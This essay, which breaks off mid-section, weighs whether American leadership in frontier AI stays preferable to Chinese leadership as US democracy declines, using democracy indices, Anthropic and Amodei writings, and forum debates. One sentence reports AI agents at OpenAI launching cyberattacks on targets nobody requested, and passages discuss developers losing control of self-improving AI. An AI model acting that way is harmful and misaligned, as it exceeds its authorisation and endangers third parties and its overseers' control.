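# Would American leadership in AI still be preferable to Chinese leadership if American democracy keeps declining?

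## The argument for keeping frontier AI in American hands, and how far American democracy has declined

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. Almost all of them come from companies in the United States and China, and the American companies are some months ahead. Training and running these models requires compute, which consists of advanced chips and the data centres that house them. American firms design the best of these chips. Over three successive administrations, the United States has used export controls (legal limits on what firms may sell abroad) to keep the most advanced chips, and the machines for making them, away from Chinese buyers. The broader aim of these controls is compute concentration, which means keeping most of the world's advanced compute within the United States and a few allies.

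Supporters of compute concentration usually argue that very powerful AI is much safer in the hands of a democracy than in the hands of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Yet three organisations that rate the world's democracies every year all lowered the American score for 2025, and one recorded the steepest one-year fall in American data going back to 1789. How much this matters for the control of AI depends on the role that the comparison between governments plays in the case for concentration, and on how large the decline really is.

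### The argument in five steps

The case for compute concentration comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI brings great military, economic and political power.
2. Compute decides who has the most advanced AI.
3. Somebody will lead. If the United States holds back, another country will move to the front.
4. The United States is a safer leader than China.
5. Therefore the United States should use export controls to keep advanced compute at home and among its allies.

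*2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sets out this case in full. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and punishment, which has limited their repression, and that powerful AI could remove that limit. The company also expects AI to find weaknesses in an enemy's software, coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and speed up research on chips and biotechnology. It cites an estimate that the Chinese firm Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington tightens its controls.

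People dispute each of these premises. Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer chips, so a sceptic could argue that compute matters less than Anthropic believes. Anthropic answers that the labs smuggle chips, rent them in foreign data centres and copy American models by harvesting their outputs through fake accounts. Other critics deny that any country has to lead. Anthropic also competes with the companies whose access to chips it wants to restrict, which is a good reason to examine each premise separately.

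The premise that the United States is the safer leader differs from the others because it is a comparison, so it requires American leaders only to be safer than Chinese ones, not to be safe. As a purely hypothetical example, American leaders with a commanding lead in AI might have a 10% chance of doing grave and lasting harm, and Chinese leaders a 40% chance. If democratic decline doubled the American figure to 20%, the premise would still hold, but the benefit of American leadership would shrink from 30 percentage points to 20. The premise would fail only if the American figure reached 40%. Even so, a smaller benefit matters for policy, because it might not outweigh the drawbacks of export controls, such as lost sales and a more hostile rivalry.

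The premise that the United States is safer than China can also fail while the rest of the argument holds. AI could be as powerful as Anthropic expects, compute as decisive, and a single leader as certain, and the United States could still be no safer than China. Export controls would then give enormous power to a country with no better claim to it than its rival. The other premises therefore can't settle doubts about the comparison, and if they are true, getting it wrong would do more harm.

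Anthropic says little about this. It writes that responsibility for the most advanced systems "should rest with democratically elected governments, not authoritarian regimes", and it counts the United States among the democracies without arguing that it is one.

### Two kinds of political system

China is a party-state, in which the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) directs the government, the courts, the army and the media. Its authority extends to the country's AI companies, which Anthropic describes as under the party's "jurisdiction and control". Chinese citizens cannot vote the party out.

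The decline of American democracy is a case of democratic backsliding, in which a country's own elected government is largely responsible for weakening its democratic institutions. In a coup, by contrast, soldiers or other outsiders seize power and cancel elections. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo called the typical form of backsliding "executive aggrandizement", in which lawfully elected leaders weaken the freedoms and institutions that limit their power while elections continue. Because the process is gradual and often technically legal, observers can disagree for years about how far it has gone.

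### How V-Dem rates a country

The most detailed measurements come from the V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. V-Dem breaks democracy down into several hundred questions, or indicators, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media and whether the legislature investigates an executive that breaks the law. For most indicators, researchers and other experts on a country answer independently, typically five or more per indicator. A statistical model combines their answers into a best estimate and a range of uncertainty. V-Dem then combines the indicators into indices that run from 0 to 1.

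The two relevant indices are the Electoral Democracy Index and the Liberal Democracy Index. The first covers the quality of elections, the right to vote, whether elected officials really govern, and the freedoms of speech and association that make elections meaningful. The second also covers the rule of law, civil liberties, and checks on the executive by the legislature and the courts.

On V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, the United States scored 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025. V-Dem estimates a 68% probability that the true 2025 value lies between 0.51 and 0.62, and even the top of that range is far below the 2024 estimate. The country now ranks 51st of 179. Its score on the Electoral Democracy Index fell less, from 0.84 to 0.74.

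A fall of 0.18 in one year is very rare. V-Dem has 25,464 yearly country scores on the Liberal Democracy Index since 1789, and only 36 of them show a larger drop from the year before. The largest drop, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded.

### What fell and what held

The decline was uneven across the parts of the overall score. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual review (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), reports that the worst fall was in legislative constraints on the executive, which dropped from 0.86 to 0.61 in a single year, the lowest level in more than a century. Some of the indicators that make up this measure fell further. On a scale from 0 to 4, the rating for oversight of the executive went from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025, and the rating for whether Congress investigates the executive in practice went from 3.7 to 2.3. V-Dem's experts now think Congress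 is unlikely to investigate illegal conduct by the administration.

Freedom of expression also fell steeply, from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025. The score for civil rights and equality before the law fell from 0.94 to 0.82 over the same two years. Judicial constraints on the executive fell less, from 0.90 in 2024 to 0.84 in 2025. Freedom of association barely changed (0.94 to 0.91), and the scores for suffrage and elected officials stayed the same.

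The score for clean elections also held steady, but this is because V-Dem's experts rate most election indicators only in election years. The 2025 scores repeat their judgement of the 2024 elections, which Nord and colleagues call free and fair. The index therefore could not show whether the electoral system was damaged during 2025. The data also do not cover the midterm elections of November 2026.

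On this evidence, Americans still choose their government, but Congress and the press do much less to restrain it between elections. The United States therefore still fits Anthropic's wording about democratically elected government, but it is uncertain whether anybody could stop that government from misusing a powerful AI system in the middle of its term. The scores fell most on the checks that would be needed to stop it.

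### China's scores, and what other raters found

China scores 0.04 on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, ranking 171st of 179 countries, and 0.07 on its Electoral Democracy Index, ranking 175th. The United States also scores well above China, 0.75 to 0.14, on V-Dem's separate measure of the liberal component, which excludes elections and covers only checks on the executive, the rule of law and civil liberties.

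Two other organisations rate both countries every year. Freedom House, an American nonprofit, scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100. Its *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that the United States fell 3 points to 81, tied for the largest drop among countries rated Free, while China stayed at 9. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), also from Freedom House, gives China 11 of 60 points for civil liberties and −2 of 40 for political rights, as the method allows scores below zero. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), the Economist Group's research arm, scores countries out of 10. Its *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) gives the United States 7.65, down from 7.85, and classes it as a "flawed democracy", as it has since 2016. It classes China as authoritarian.

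| Index | United States, 2024 | United States, 2025 | China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index (0–1) | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| V-Dem Electoral Democracy Index (0–1) | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Freedom House (0–100) | 84 | 81 (Free) | 9 (Not Free) |
| EIU (0–10) | 7.85 | 7.65 (flawed democracy) | authoritarian |

V-Dem, Freedom House and EIU all lowered their scores for American democracy, and all three score China far below the United States. The American score fell by 24% on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, but by less than 4% at Freedom House and less than 3% at EIU.

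The indices differ partly because they measure different things. EIU includes political participation, and American turnout in 2024 was the second highest in over a century. Its score for the functioning of American government fell from 6.43 to 5.71, the lowest since the index began, but EIU credits the courts, which it says "held the line" in 2025, with limiting the overall decline. Freedom House blames the decline on gridlock in Congress, growing claims of unilateral presidential power, reprisals for nonviolent speech and weaker safeguards against corruption.

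The decline began before 2025. Freedom House's score for the United States fell 12 points over two decades, under presidents of both parties. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* shows that V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.85 in 2015 to 0.73 in 2020, then recovered to 0.79 by 2023. A fourth rater, the Polity Project, is much more pessimistic. It cut the American score from +10 to +5 in 2020, on a scale from −10 to +10, and wrote in January 2025 that the country was no longer a democracy. However, Polity has lacked steady funding and no longer issues annual updates.

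Ordinary Americans are unhappy with their democracy as well, but their views depend partly on who is in office. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Republicans who called American democracy a good example for other countries rose from 17% in April 2024, under President Biden, to 38% in March 2026, under President Trump. Among Democrats, it fell from 22% to 12%. This raises the question of whether experts' judgement also depends partly on who is in office.

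### Can the experts be trusted?

Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked at indicators that need little judgement to record, such as how well incumbents do in elections. They found little evidence of global democratic decline over the previous decade, even though experts' ratings had fallen. One explanation they considered was that experts had grown gloomier, perhaps because everybody around them was talking about democratic decline. The other was that leaders had found subtler ways to undermine democracy that do not show up in election results. Little and Meng could not rule out the second explanation, but argued that the existing evidence did not justify claims of a major global decline.

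Several researchers replied. Gorokhovskaia (2023), writing for Freedom House, argued in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that the two sides reached different results because they used different ranges of indicators. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, looked for signs of bias in surveys of academics about American democracy. Experts who had worked for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than other experts, and neither were those who spoke out about American democracy on Twitter. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the comparisons would not reveal a bias that all the experts shared, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not test Little and Meng's hypothesis directly.

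In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues built a method that maps observable facts onto the experts' scores, to see how much of the decline would remain without the raters' impressions. Both camps said the result supported them. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, their 2024 response to the critics, Little and Meng note that Weitzel and colleagues present their findings as evidence of backsliding while conceding that the changes are tiny and well within the margin of error.

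This trade-off may be unavoidable. Subjective measures leave more room for bias, while more objective ones can miss kinds of erosion that are hard to measure, according to a guide from the academic consortium Democratic Erosion (2025). A researcher studying congressional oversight, for example, can count hearings, but somebody has to judge whether they were serious.

The dispute matters less for the American figures. Little and Meng question the average trend across some 200 countries, and they say explicitly that they do not claim any individual country's score is wrong or that worries about a prominent case are misplaced. General pessimism among experts would also be a poor explanation for the fall in the American score in 2025, because it should have lowered scores everywhere. That year, 175 of 179 countries saw no statistically significant change on the Liberal Democracy Index.

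Experts may still be too gloomy about the United States in particular, and election results can't settle the matter because the country held no national election in 2025. Events that don't depend on the experts' mood can help a little. Nord and colleagues count 225 executive orders that year against 49 laws from Congress, most of them on minor matters, and note that the president fired inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, at 17 or more agencies. EIU adds that Congress's auditor opened 39 investigations into possible breaches of the law. The meaning of these events is still open to argument. Supporters of the "unitary executive" theory, which holds that the president alone has authority over the executive branch, see such dismissals as an elected leader's lawful control of the government.

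Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators criticize the project's *Democracy Report 2026* in a commentary published in the report itself. They object to its "inflated language" and its lack of attention to uncertainty, and they think it overstates the global decline. Even so, they call the American drop "the big story" of the year and accept that it is the largest in the country's history. Their acceptance deserves some weight because they criticize the report for exaggeration elsewhere. A cautious reader can be fairly confident that American democracy declined in 2025 and that the checks on the president weakened most, but much less confident about the exact size of the decline.

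### Why a democracy score cannot settle who should control AI

The gap between the United States' score of 0.57 and China's 0.04 is not enough to conclude that the United States would be the safer leader, for several reasons.

Countries can reach the same score on the Liberal Democracy Index in different ways. Tanzania and Indonesia both score 0.30, but Indonesia has the higher electoral score (0.46 against 0.36) and Tanzania has the higher liberal component (0.70 against 0.56). These differences could be decisive for the control of AI. A court or a newspaper might stop a leader from secretly turning an AI system on political opponents next month. Universal suffrage raises a country's score but does little to prevent such abuse.

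The index also doesn't measure risk. V-Dem's method provides no way to convert a gap of 0.53 into the probabilities that the argument for compute concentration depends on, or to work out how much more dangerous a fall of 0.18 makes American leadership. The experts also rate only how a country governs itself and not how it treats foreigners, although most of the world's people live outside both the United States and China and would have to deal with whichever country led.

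Democracy scores can mislead about how easily people could remove a bad government, because an autocracy with a higher score can be harder to replace. Little and Meng point out that most indices rate autocracies with parties, legislatures and courts as more democratic than one-man dictatorships. Yet research finds that these are the most durable autocracies, partly because their rulers use such institutions to win over rivals and keep watch on citizens.

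Finally, V-Dem's 2025 scores describe conditions on December 31 of that year, when governments still depended on large numbers of officials, soldiers and police to carry out their orders. Anthropic's main fear about the CCP is that AI will end this dependence. The same technology would end it for the US government too, and no country in V-Dem's data, whatever its score, has yet had to restrain a government that didn't need those people.

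## The case that a weakened American democracy is still the safer holder

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have made one of the fullest public cases for American leadership in AI. Amodei also warns that democratic governments could turn AI against their own citizens, so his essays are a good place to look for an argument that allows for democratic decline. Among writers outside the industry who also prefer American leadership, some think American leaders would behave better with such power, while others think American institutions would limit the damage if those leaders behaved badly.

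### Why Anthropic wants democracies to lead

Anthropic argues that whichever political system produces the most advanced AI will shape the rules for developing and using it, and that those rules will help determine whether the technology is safe and whose interests it serves.

The main evidence about China is that the CCP already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents, and hack foreign companies and governments. In Xinjiang, the western region where most of China's Uyghurs live, security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications. China also exports this technology, which has helped rulers elsewhere stifle dissent. Anthropic expects frontier AI to make all of this cheaper and more pervasive.

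Anthropic then describes two versions of 2028. In the first, Washington has tightened its export controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead gives the United States and its allies time to set norms and some leverage over Beijing on AI safety. In the second, the export controls still have loopholes and Chinese labs are only a few months behind. Companies in both countries feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

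A long lead would therefore keep the most powerful systems away from the CCP and give American developers time to be careful. The second benefit depends on how the United States uses the time, because developers with a 12-month lead could still choose not to be cautious.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei gives two reasons why he thinks it matters so much which country develops advanced AI first. Only a country with comparable AI could defend itself against AI-controlled drones or cyberattacks, and each generation of AI helps to build the next, so an early lead could grow until nobody could catch up. He fears that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be "the default outcome" within China, whose citizens have no say in what their government does. A democratic government would first have to get around existing safeguards.

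### What Amodei says about abuse by democracies

Amodei lists, in order of severity, four groups that might use AI to seize or entrench power: the CCP, democracies with competitive AI industries, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own.

Amodei says he worries about those with the most access to AI, the most political power at the start, or a history of repression. The United States is ahead of China in access to AI and is at least as powerful, so he must rank the CCP first mainly because of how it governs. He says as much when he singles out China for combining skill in AI with autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state. His ranking could therefore change if the American government became much more autocratic, though he doesn't say how autocratic it would have to become.

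Amodei warns that a democratic government could use AI to get around the laws and norms that stop soldiers and intelligence agencies from acting against their own population, because AI tools need very few people to operate them. In the United States, these safeguards include the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army for policing. Amodei adds that some safeguards "are already gradually eroding in some democracies", without naming the countries. He compares democracies to an immune system, which people need to fight disease but which can also attack the body.

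Amodei's general rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries." He turned this rule into more detailed proposals in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Across the two essays, he proposes these limits on democratic governments:

| Use of AI | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Mass surveillance of citizens | Treat as entirely illegitimate; pass stronger civil liberties laws, or perhaps a constitutional amendment; stop agencies from buying bulk personal data from private companies |
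| Mass propaganda aimed at citizens | Treat as entirely illegitimate |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Ban their use at home, ideally including by police; elsewhere, require them to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers |
| Strategic advice to leaders | Allow it, with great care and with guardrails against abuse |
| Regulatory or legal action against a person or organisation | Guarantee the target access to AI at least as capable as the government's |

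The proposals on surveillance respond to a gap in American law. Amodei thinks it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation people have in public. Until recently this would have been useless, because nobody could have listened to all the recordings. AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens.

His main fear about weapons is having too few "fingers on the button". A drone army might obey an unlawful order that human soldiers may refuse. He suggests that judges or a legal review panel could control an off switch, or that developers could train the weapons to seek out and obey legitimate oversight.

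These proposals are serious and go well beyond anything in Anthropic's paper, but Congress would have to pass the surveillance laws, and the executive branch would have to accept limits on its own weapons. V-Dem found that Congress's ability to restrain the president had fallen more than any other part of American democracy. Amodei himself complained in January that American policymakers had largely rejected even export controls and modest regulation.

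Amodei says democracies should have powerful AI "carefully and within limits", but he doesn't make export controls wait for those limits. He wants the controls now because he expects the critical period for building very powerful AI to fall within the next several years, while China still can't make enough advanced chips. If he is right, the United States could gain its lead before it has safeguards, and it might never adopt them.

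### From keeping the lead to slowing down

Amodei's views on the speed of AI development changed during 2026, but his view of China did not. In January he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. He thought chip controls could give democracies at most a few years to build AI more carefully.

By September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says this is because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposes that AI companies give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian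 ones. He thinks companies could slow down without giving up the American lead.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) describes the international step as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei still rejects a halt to AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) supports the view that the United States can slow down safely. Parrack estimates that the country has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI improves, more compute means more AI researchers running experiments and more AI workers in the economy or, if needed, the military. A lead in compute could therefore matter more than a few months' lead in research.

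If the United States has a large enough lead over China to slow down and fix technical problems, it probably also has time to adopt limits on its own government. The race with China would then be a weaker excuse for putting those limits off.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls Amodei's argument about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter, and why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to make these irrelevant.

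### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic would profit from many of the policies it recommends. Besides the chip controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors, it wants the government to deter Chinese labs from copying American models and to promote exports of American AI.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower one. The company was preparing to go public, had been profitable for two straight quarters and put its potential market at $30 trillion. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Critics quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* accused the company of stoking fear to limit competition. Others pointed to its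 $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which supplies software to military and intelligence agencies.

None of this makes the argument wrong. Some of Amodei's other proposals, including mandatory testing of frontier models and a government power to block their release, would burden Anthropic as well as its rivals. He also wants protection against political favouritism in the use of that power, which suggests he doesn't assume officials will always act in good faith.

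The company's interests are a better reason to look closely at what it leaves out. A company that sells to the US government and wants its help against foreign competitors has an incentive not to ask publicly whether that government can still be trusted with such power.

### Arguments from outside the industry

OscarD (2025) asks what would happen over the very long term if a lead in AI gave the CCP lasting control of the future. The essay, *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

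OscarD, who is not American, gives the CCP more credit than Anthropic does. OscarD takes a broadly utilitarian view, judging futures mainly by how well people's lives go rather than valuing democracy or human rights for their own sake, and thinks a CCP-led future might be fairly good for the average person. A party that knew nobody could overthrow it might have less reason to police speech, and very capable AI might help a planned economy avoid disasters such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward. But OscarD admits that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control, even when secure.

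The case for the United States rests instead on moral progress. Over recent centuries, many societies have given more weight to the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. OscarD's impression is that most of these changes began in the West, and that liberal societies are much better at taking strange new ideas seriously. The best possible future probably depends on moral ideas that few people hold today, so a society that can't debate them openly would miss most of what it could achieve. OscarD also expects that less work would go into keeping AI under human control if China led.

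The most useful example in the essay is Taiwan, which shares much of its cultural heritage with mainland China but developed democratic institutions. OscarD judges it to be much more liberal and pluralistic than the mainland, which suggests that the problem is the CCP's system of government rather than Chinese people or values. The same reasoning applies to the United States, though OscarD doesn't extend it there. If institutions explain the difference between Taiwan and the mainland, American culture won't protect Americans when their institutions weaken.

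Users of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a major topic, debated the question *Why should I assume CCP AGI is worse than USG AGI?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans at most tasks, and USG is the US government.) One participant preferred the American side because a government should answer to the people it serves, which requires elections and a free press. Another praised the American system's ability to change with public opinion and to keep any one person from having too much power. A third pointed out that a private company would probably build the first American AGI, and expected that AGI to be less closely aligned with the current administration than a Chinese company's AGI would be with the CCP.

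Several participants thought the argument was out of date. The one who praised the American system was describing the government of the last 50 years, and doubted that the description fitted the present or the coming decade. Another thought bureaucratic inertia might have kept past administrations behaving democratically even if they had overwhelming AI, but that the current administration was far more willing to test the limits of its power. Supporters of the unitary executive theory would dispute that description of the current administration.

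### Good leaders and correctable systems

These arguments combine two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that American leaders are better people than Chinese leaders, or at least have better values, and so would be less likely to abuse powerful AI. The other is that the American system is better at correcting leaders who do abuse their power, by blocking them in office or replacing them.

The claim about better leaders depends on who holds office, so it fails for as long as a bad president serves. It also leads quickly to arguments that neither side can win. Republicans and Democrats disagree about which presidents have been bad, and participants on LessWrong disagreed about whether President Trump's election reflected American culture or just a flawed voting method.

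The claim about correction doesn't have this problem. Courts, elections and a free press exist partly to deal with bad leaders, so a bad president doesn't refute the claim. People can also accept it without agreeing on which presidents have been bad.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much depends on whether institutions can stop a leader from misusing AI. Suppose that any leader with a commanding lead in AI, American or Chinese, has a 50% chance of trying to misuse it, and that American institutions would stop 60% of attempts while Chinese institutions would stop 10%. The chance of successful misuse is then 20% under American leadership and 45% under Chinese leadership, even though both leaders are equally likely to try. If the American president is certain to try, the American risk doubles to 40%, which is still below the Chinese risk. But if American institutions have also weakened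 and would stop only 30% of attempts, the American risk rises to 70%.

The case for American leadership can hold under a bad administration, but it might not if that administration also disables the institutions meant to correct it. Democratic backsliding is dangerous even under leaders whose policies are otherwise popular or sensible, because it can do lasting damage to the means of removing the next leader, who may be worse.

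A lead of 12 to 24 months could begin and end within a single four-year presidential term. Voters might remove a president who misused AI, but too late to prevent the harm. Congress, the courts, the press or people inside the government and the AI companies would have to stop the misuse before then. OscarD's argument about moral progress concerns a much longer period, so one bad term would hardly affect it, provided that the people in power could not use AI to stay there permanently.

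### What if the leading democracy stops being one?

Most of Anthropic's argument is about "democracies" as a group. Chhabra, testifying for the company before the US Senate in December 2025, contrasted "democracies with rule of law" with authoritarian states. In the 2028 paper, Anthropic says its concern is with "any powerful authoritarian political systems" that have frontier AI. If the company means this literally, its concern would extend to an authoritarian United States.

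Anthropic doesn't discuss that possibility. It comes closest when it lists "resilience" as one of four areas of competition with China. By resilience it means a country's ability to stay stable and make good policy during the economic upheaval that AI may bring. It calls resilience important but sets it aside.

Amodei goes further in his June essay and proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like the ones he recommends for the United States. He also says the most powerful countries should be democracies, "or at least that strong protections exist against AI-driven repression". Whether those protections exist is a better test than whether a country is called a democracy, because it depends on what the government can actually do to its citizens.

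Amodei describes how countries could join, but he doesn't say who would judge whether they had met the conditions or what would happen to a member that later stopped meeting them. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the others would find it hard to enforce safeguards in Washington. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* also objects that risks such as engineered diseases would spread well beyond a closed group of states.

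It is also unclear what democratic control of AI would require in practice. Amodei says his essays have constantly stressed that AI must be "governed by legitimate democratic processes". In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) replies that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people. Even in a democracy, the public can have little control over what a company builds.

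If the United States no longer qualified as a democracy, Anthropic's stated principle would give no reason to prefer it to China. A defender could still argue that the United States was the less dangerous of two bad options, but would have to compare what each government could do and who could stop it. Another argument would be for moving the lead to the remaining democracies. Firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply essential chips and chipmaking machines, so those countries would have some leverage over Washington. Neither Anthropic's paper nor Amodei's June essay discusses how they might use it.

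## The case that the difference is too small to rely on, or favours China

Critics of American leadership in AI make two claims. The first is that nobody has shown the world would be better off if the United States led, especially the billions of people who are citizens of neither country. Thin evidence for the United States is enough to support this claim. The second, stronger claim is that China would be the better leader, which requires evidence in China's favour.

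### Better for whom?

In 2025, someone who was neither American nor Chinese asked on LessWrong, *Why should I assume CCP AGI is worse than USG AGI?* They accepted, for the sake of argument, that an AGI would serve the national interest of whichever great power built it, and asked why a foreigner should prefer one power to the other. One participant complained that people who call a Chinese AGI worse don't often specify "worse for who".

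Some participants favoured China or thought it would make little difference which country led, while several who favoured the United States praised institutions that mainly serve Americans. A Nigerian or a Chilean can't vote in American elections, so it isn't obvious what they gain from them. One participant gave a reason to prefer the United States that does apply to foreigners, who would also benefit from early warnings about dangerous AI development. They argued that Chinese censorship would make the world less likely to learn about near misses and reckless decisions, and cited the CCP's suppression of information about the origins of COVID as an example.

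Other participants argued about national values. One cited a 2011 study by Christian Welzel, who used survey data from 87 countries to compare support for personal autonomy, gender equality and free expression. Educated East Asians supported these values as strongly as Westerners did, and the difference between Asia and the West was no longer statistically significant once Welzel accounted for levels of development. This is good evidence against the idea that Chinese people have worse values, but much weaker evidence about the CCP.

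Another participant found American values more appealing but also more dangerous, because Americans tend to think their values are right for everybody and so might be more tempted to impose them on the world. That is a guess about how ideals turn into policy, and each country's conduct abroad is better evidence.

The most useful replies concerned the size of the American advantage. One participant imagined a 15% chance of catastrophe if the United States led and a 22% chance if China did, but worried that a national effort to win would make American AI more dangerous. If the rush raised the American risk to 25%, for example, Chinese leadership without such a rush would be safer.

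Another participant pointed out that people rarely choose between American AGI and Chinese AGI. More realistically, they choose whether China gets AGI 6 to 12 months after the United States or 3 to 6. On this view, export controls lengthen the American lead by a few months, so it is a mistake to credit them with the whole difference between an American future and a Chinese one. Those months would be decisive only if Amodei is right that an early lead could grow until nobody could catch up.

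Uncertainty about which country's leadership would be better weakens the case for American leadership without removing it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that American leadership would be better for the world, and a 40% chance that Chinese leadership would be better by the same amount. The expected benefit of American leadership is then only a fifth (60% minus 40%) of what it would be if they were certain, and democratic decline shrinks it further by pushing the 60% closer to 50%. They should still prefer American leadership if it requires no sacrifice, but they shouldn't accept a much more dangerous race to secure it.

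### Would a secure ruler be lenient?

The blogger Scott Alexander has a different reason for thinking that the winner's nationality matters little. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an Astral Codex Ten post written while Joe Biden was president, he argues that being first with an ordinary technology, such as electricity or cars, doesn't give a country lasting power, because others soon catch up. He thinks a short lead in AI would be decisive only if AI improved itself extremely fast and became a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all tasks. He expects developers in any country to lose control of an AI that improved so quickly.

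This leaves the unlikely case in which a superintelligence arrives suddenly and still obeys its makers. Alexander thinks even Xi Jinping, China's leader, would then have little reason to oppress anybody. Alexander argues that Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he was afraid they would revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler with a superintelligence. Such a ruler would also be so rich that sharing the wealth would cost almost nothing. Alexander admits that this depends on the ruler not being "actively a sadist", but thinks that Xi, Biden and Mark Zuckerberg are not sadists.

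As OscarD conceded, though, authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when they were secure. Victor Shih, a political scientist at UC San Diego who studies China's leaders, suggests one explanation in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*). According to Shih, the party wants to keep its power, not just survive. Its leaders would reject a policy that made scientists more independent even if they knew the party would survive it, and they would accept some deaths or a few years of slower growth as a result. They would still want to control banks, scientists and everybody else after a superintelligence had removed their fear of revolt.

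Chinese history also suggests that rulers relax control when they need something from their people. Deng Xiaoping loosened the party's control of the economy after 1978, when the country was poor and the party needed growth. In 1989, when protesters asked for political change, Deng backed using the army against them. A ruler with a superintelligence would have less to fear from the public but would also need much less from it, so it's hard to say whether that ruler would relax control.

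A ruler would also not become secure immediately. For months or years, AI could be good enough to find every dissident while the ruler still feared rivals, and repression during that period could be severe.

Even if Alexander is right, the argument supports only the claim that the difference between the two countries is small. It doesn't favour China, because an American ruler with a superintelligence would have just as little reason to repress people. Alexander concludes that replacing one country's political system with the other's matters less than the chance that humanity survives.

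### Who would share the wealth?

The argument that China would be the better leader is partly economic. If AI did most of the work, people without wages would depend on whoever controlled it. One participant in the 2025 LessWrong debate expected the CCP to share the proceeds more fairly. They argued that in the United States, productivity has grown for about 50 years while working-class wages have stagnated and the very rich have become richer. China, by contrast, keeps its capitalists under control. Xi's "common prosperity" campaign makes lower inequality an official goal.

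Xi's policies are less generous than the slogan suggests. Another participant pointed out that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism", meaning benefits that might make people lazy. During downturns, his government has preferred investing in strategic industries to helping households spend more. In the interview with Patel, Shih described a banking system that fits this pattern. Chinese savers earn about 1% on their deposits, and capital controls stop them from moving much money abroad. State banks then lend the money to industries the government favours, even if the borrowers never make a profit. The system thus moves resources from households to industry.

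Abundant AI could make the Chinese Communist Party more generous, since welfare would become much cheaper. But Chinese citizens could not vote for more welfare if the party decided against it. The participant who defended the United States thought that American politics would shift quickly towards something like a universal income if AI transformed people's finances. This is far from certain, since Americans have had the vote throughout the 50 years of stagnant wages. The prediction also depends on elections still deciding economic policy by the time most people have lost their jobs.

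### A party that wants brakes

The most serious argument for China concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In October 2025, a LessWrong user asked *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?* ("X risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.) The user expected that governments would eventually have to shut down or take over profitable and popular AI projects for everybody's sake, and could not say they would bet on the United States to do it.

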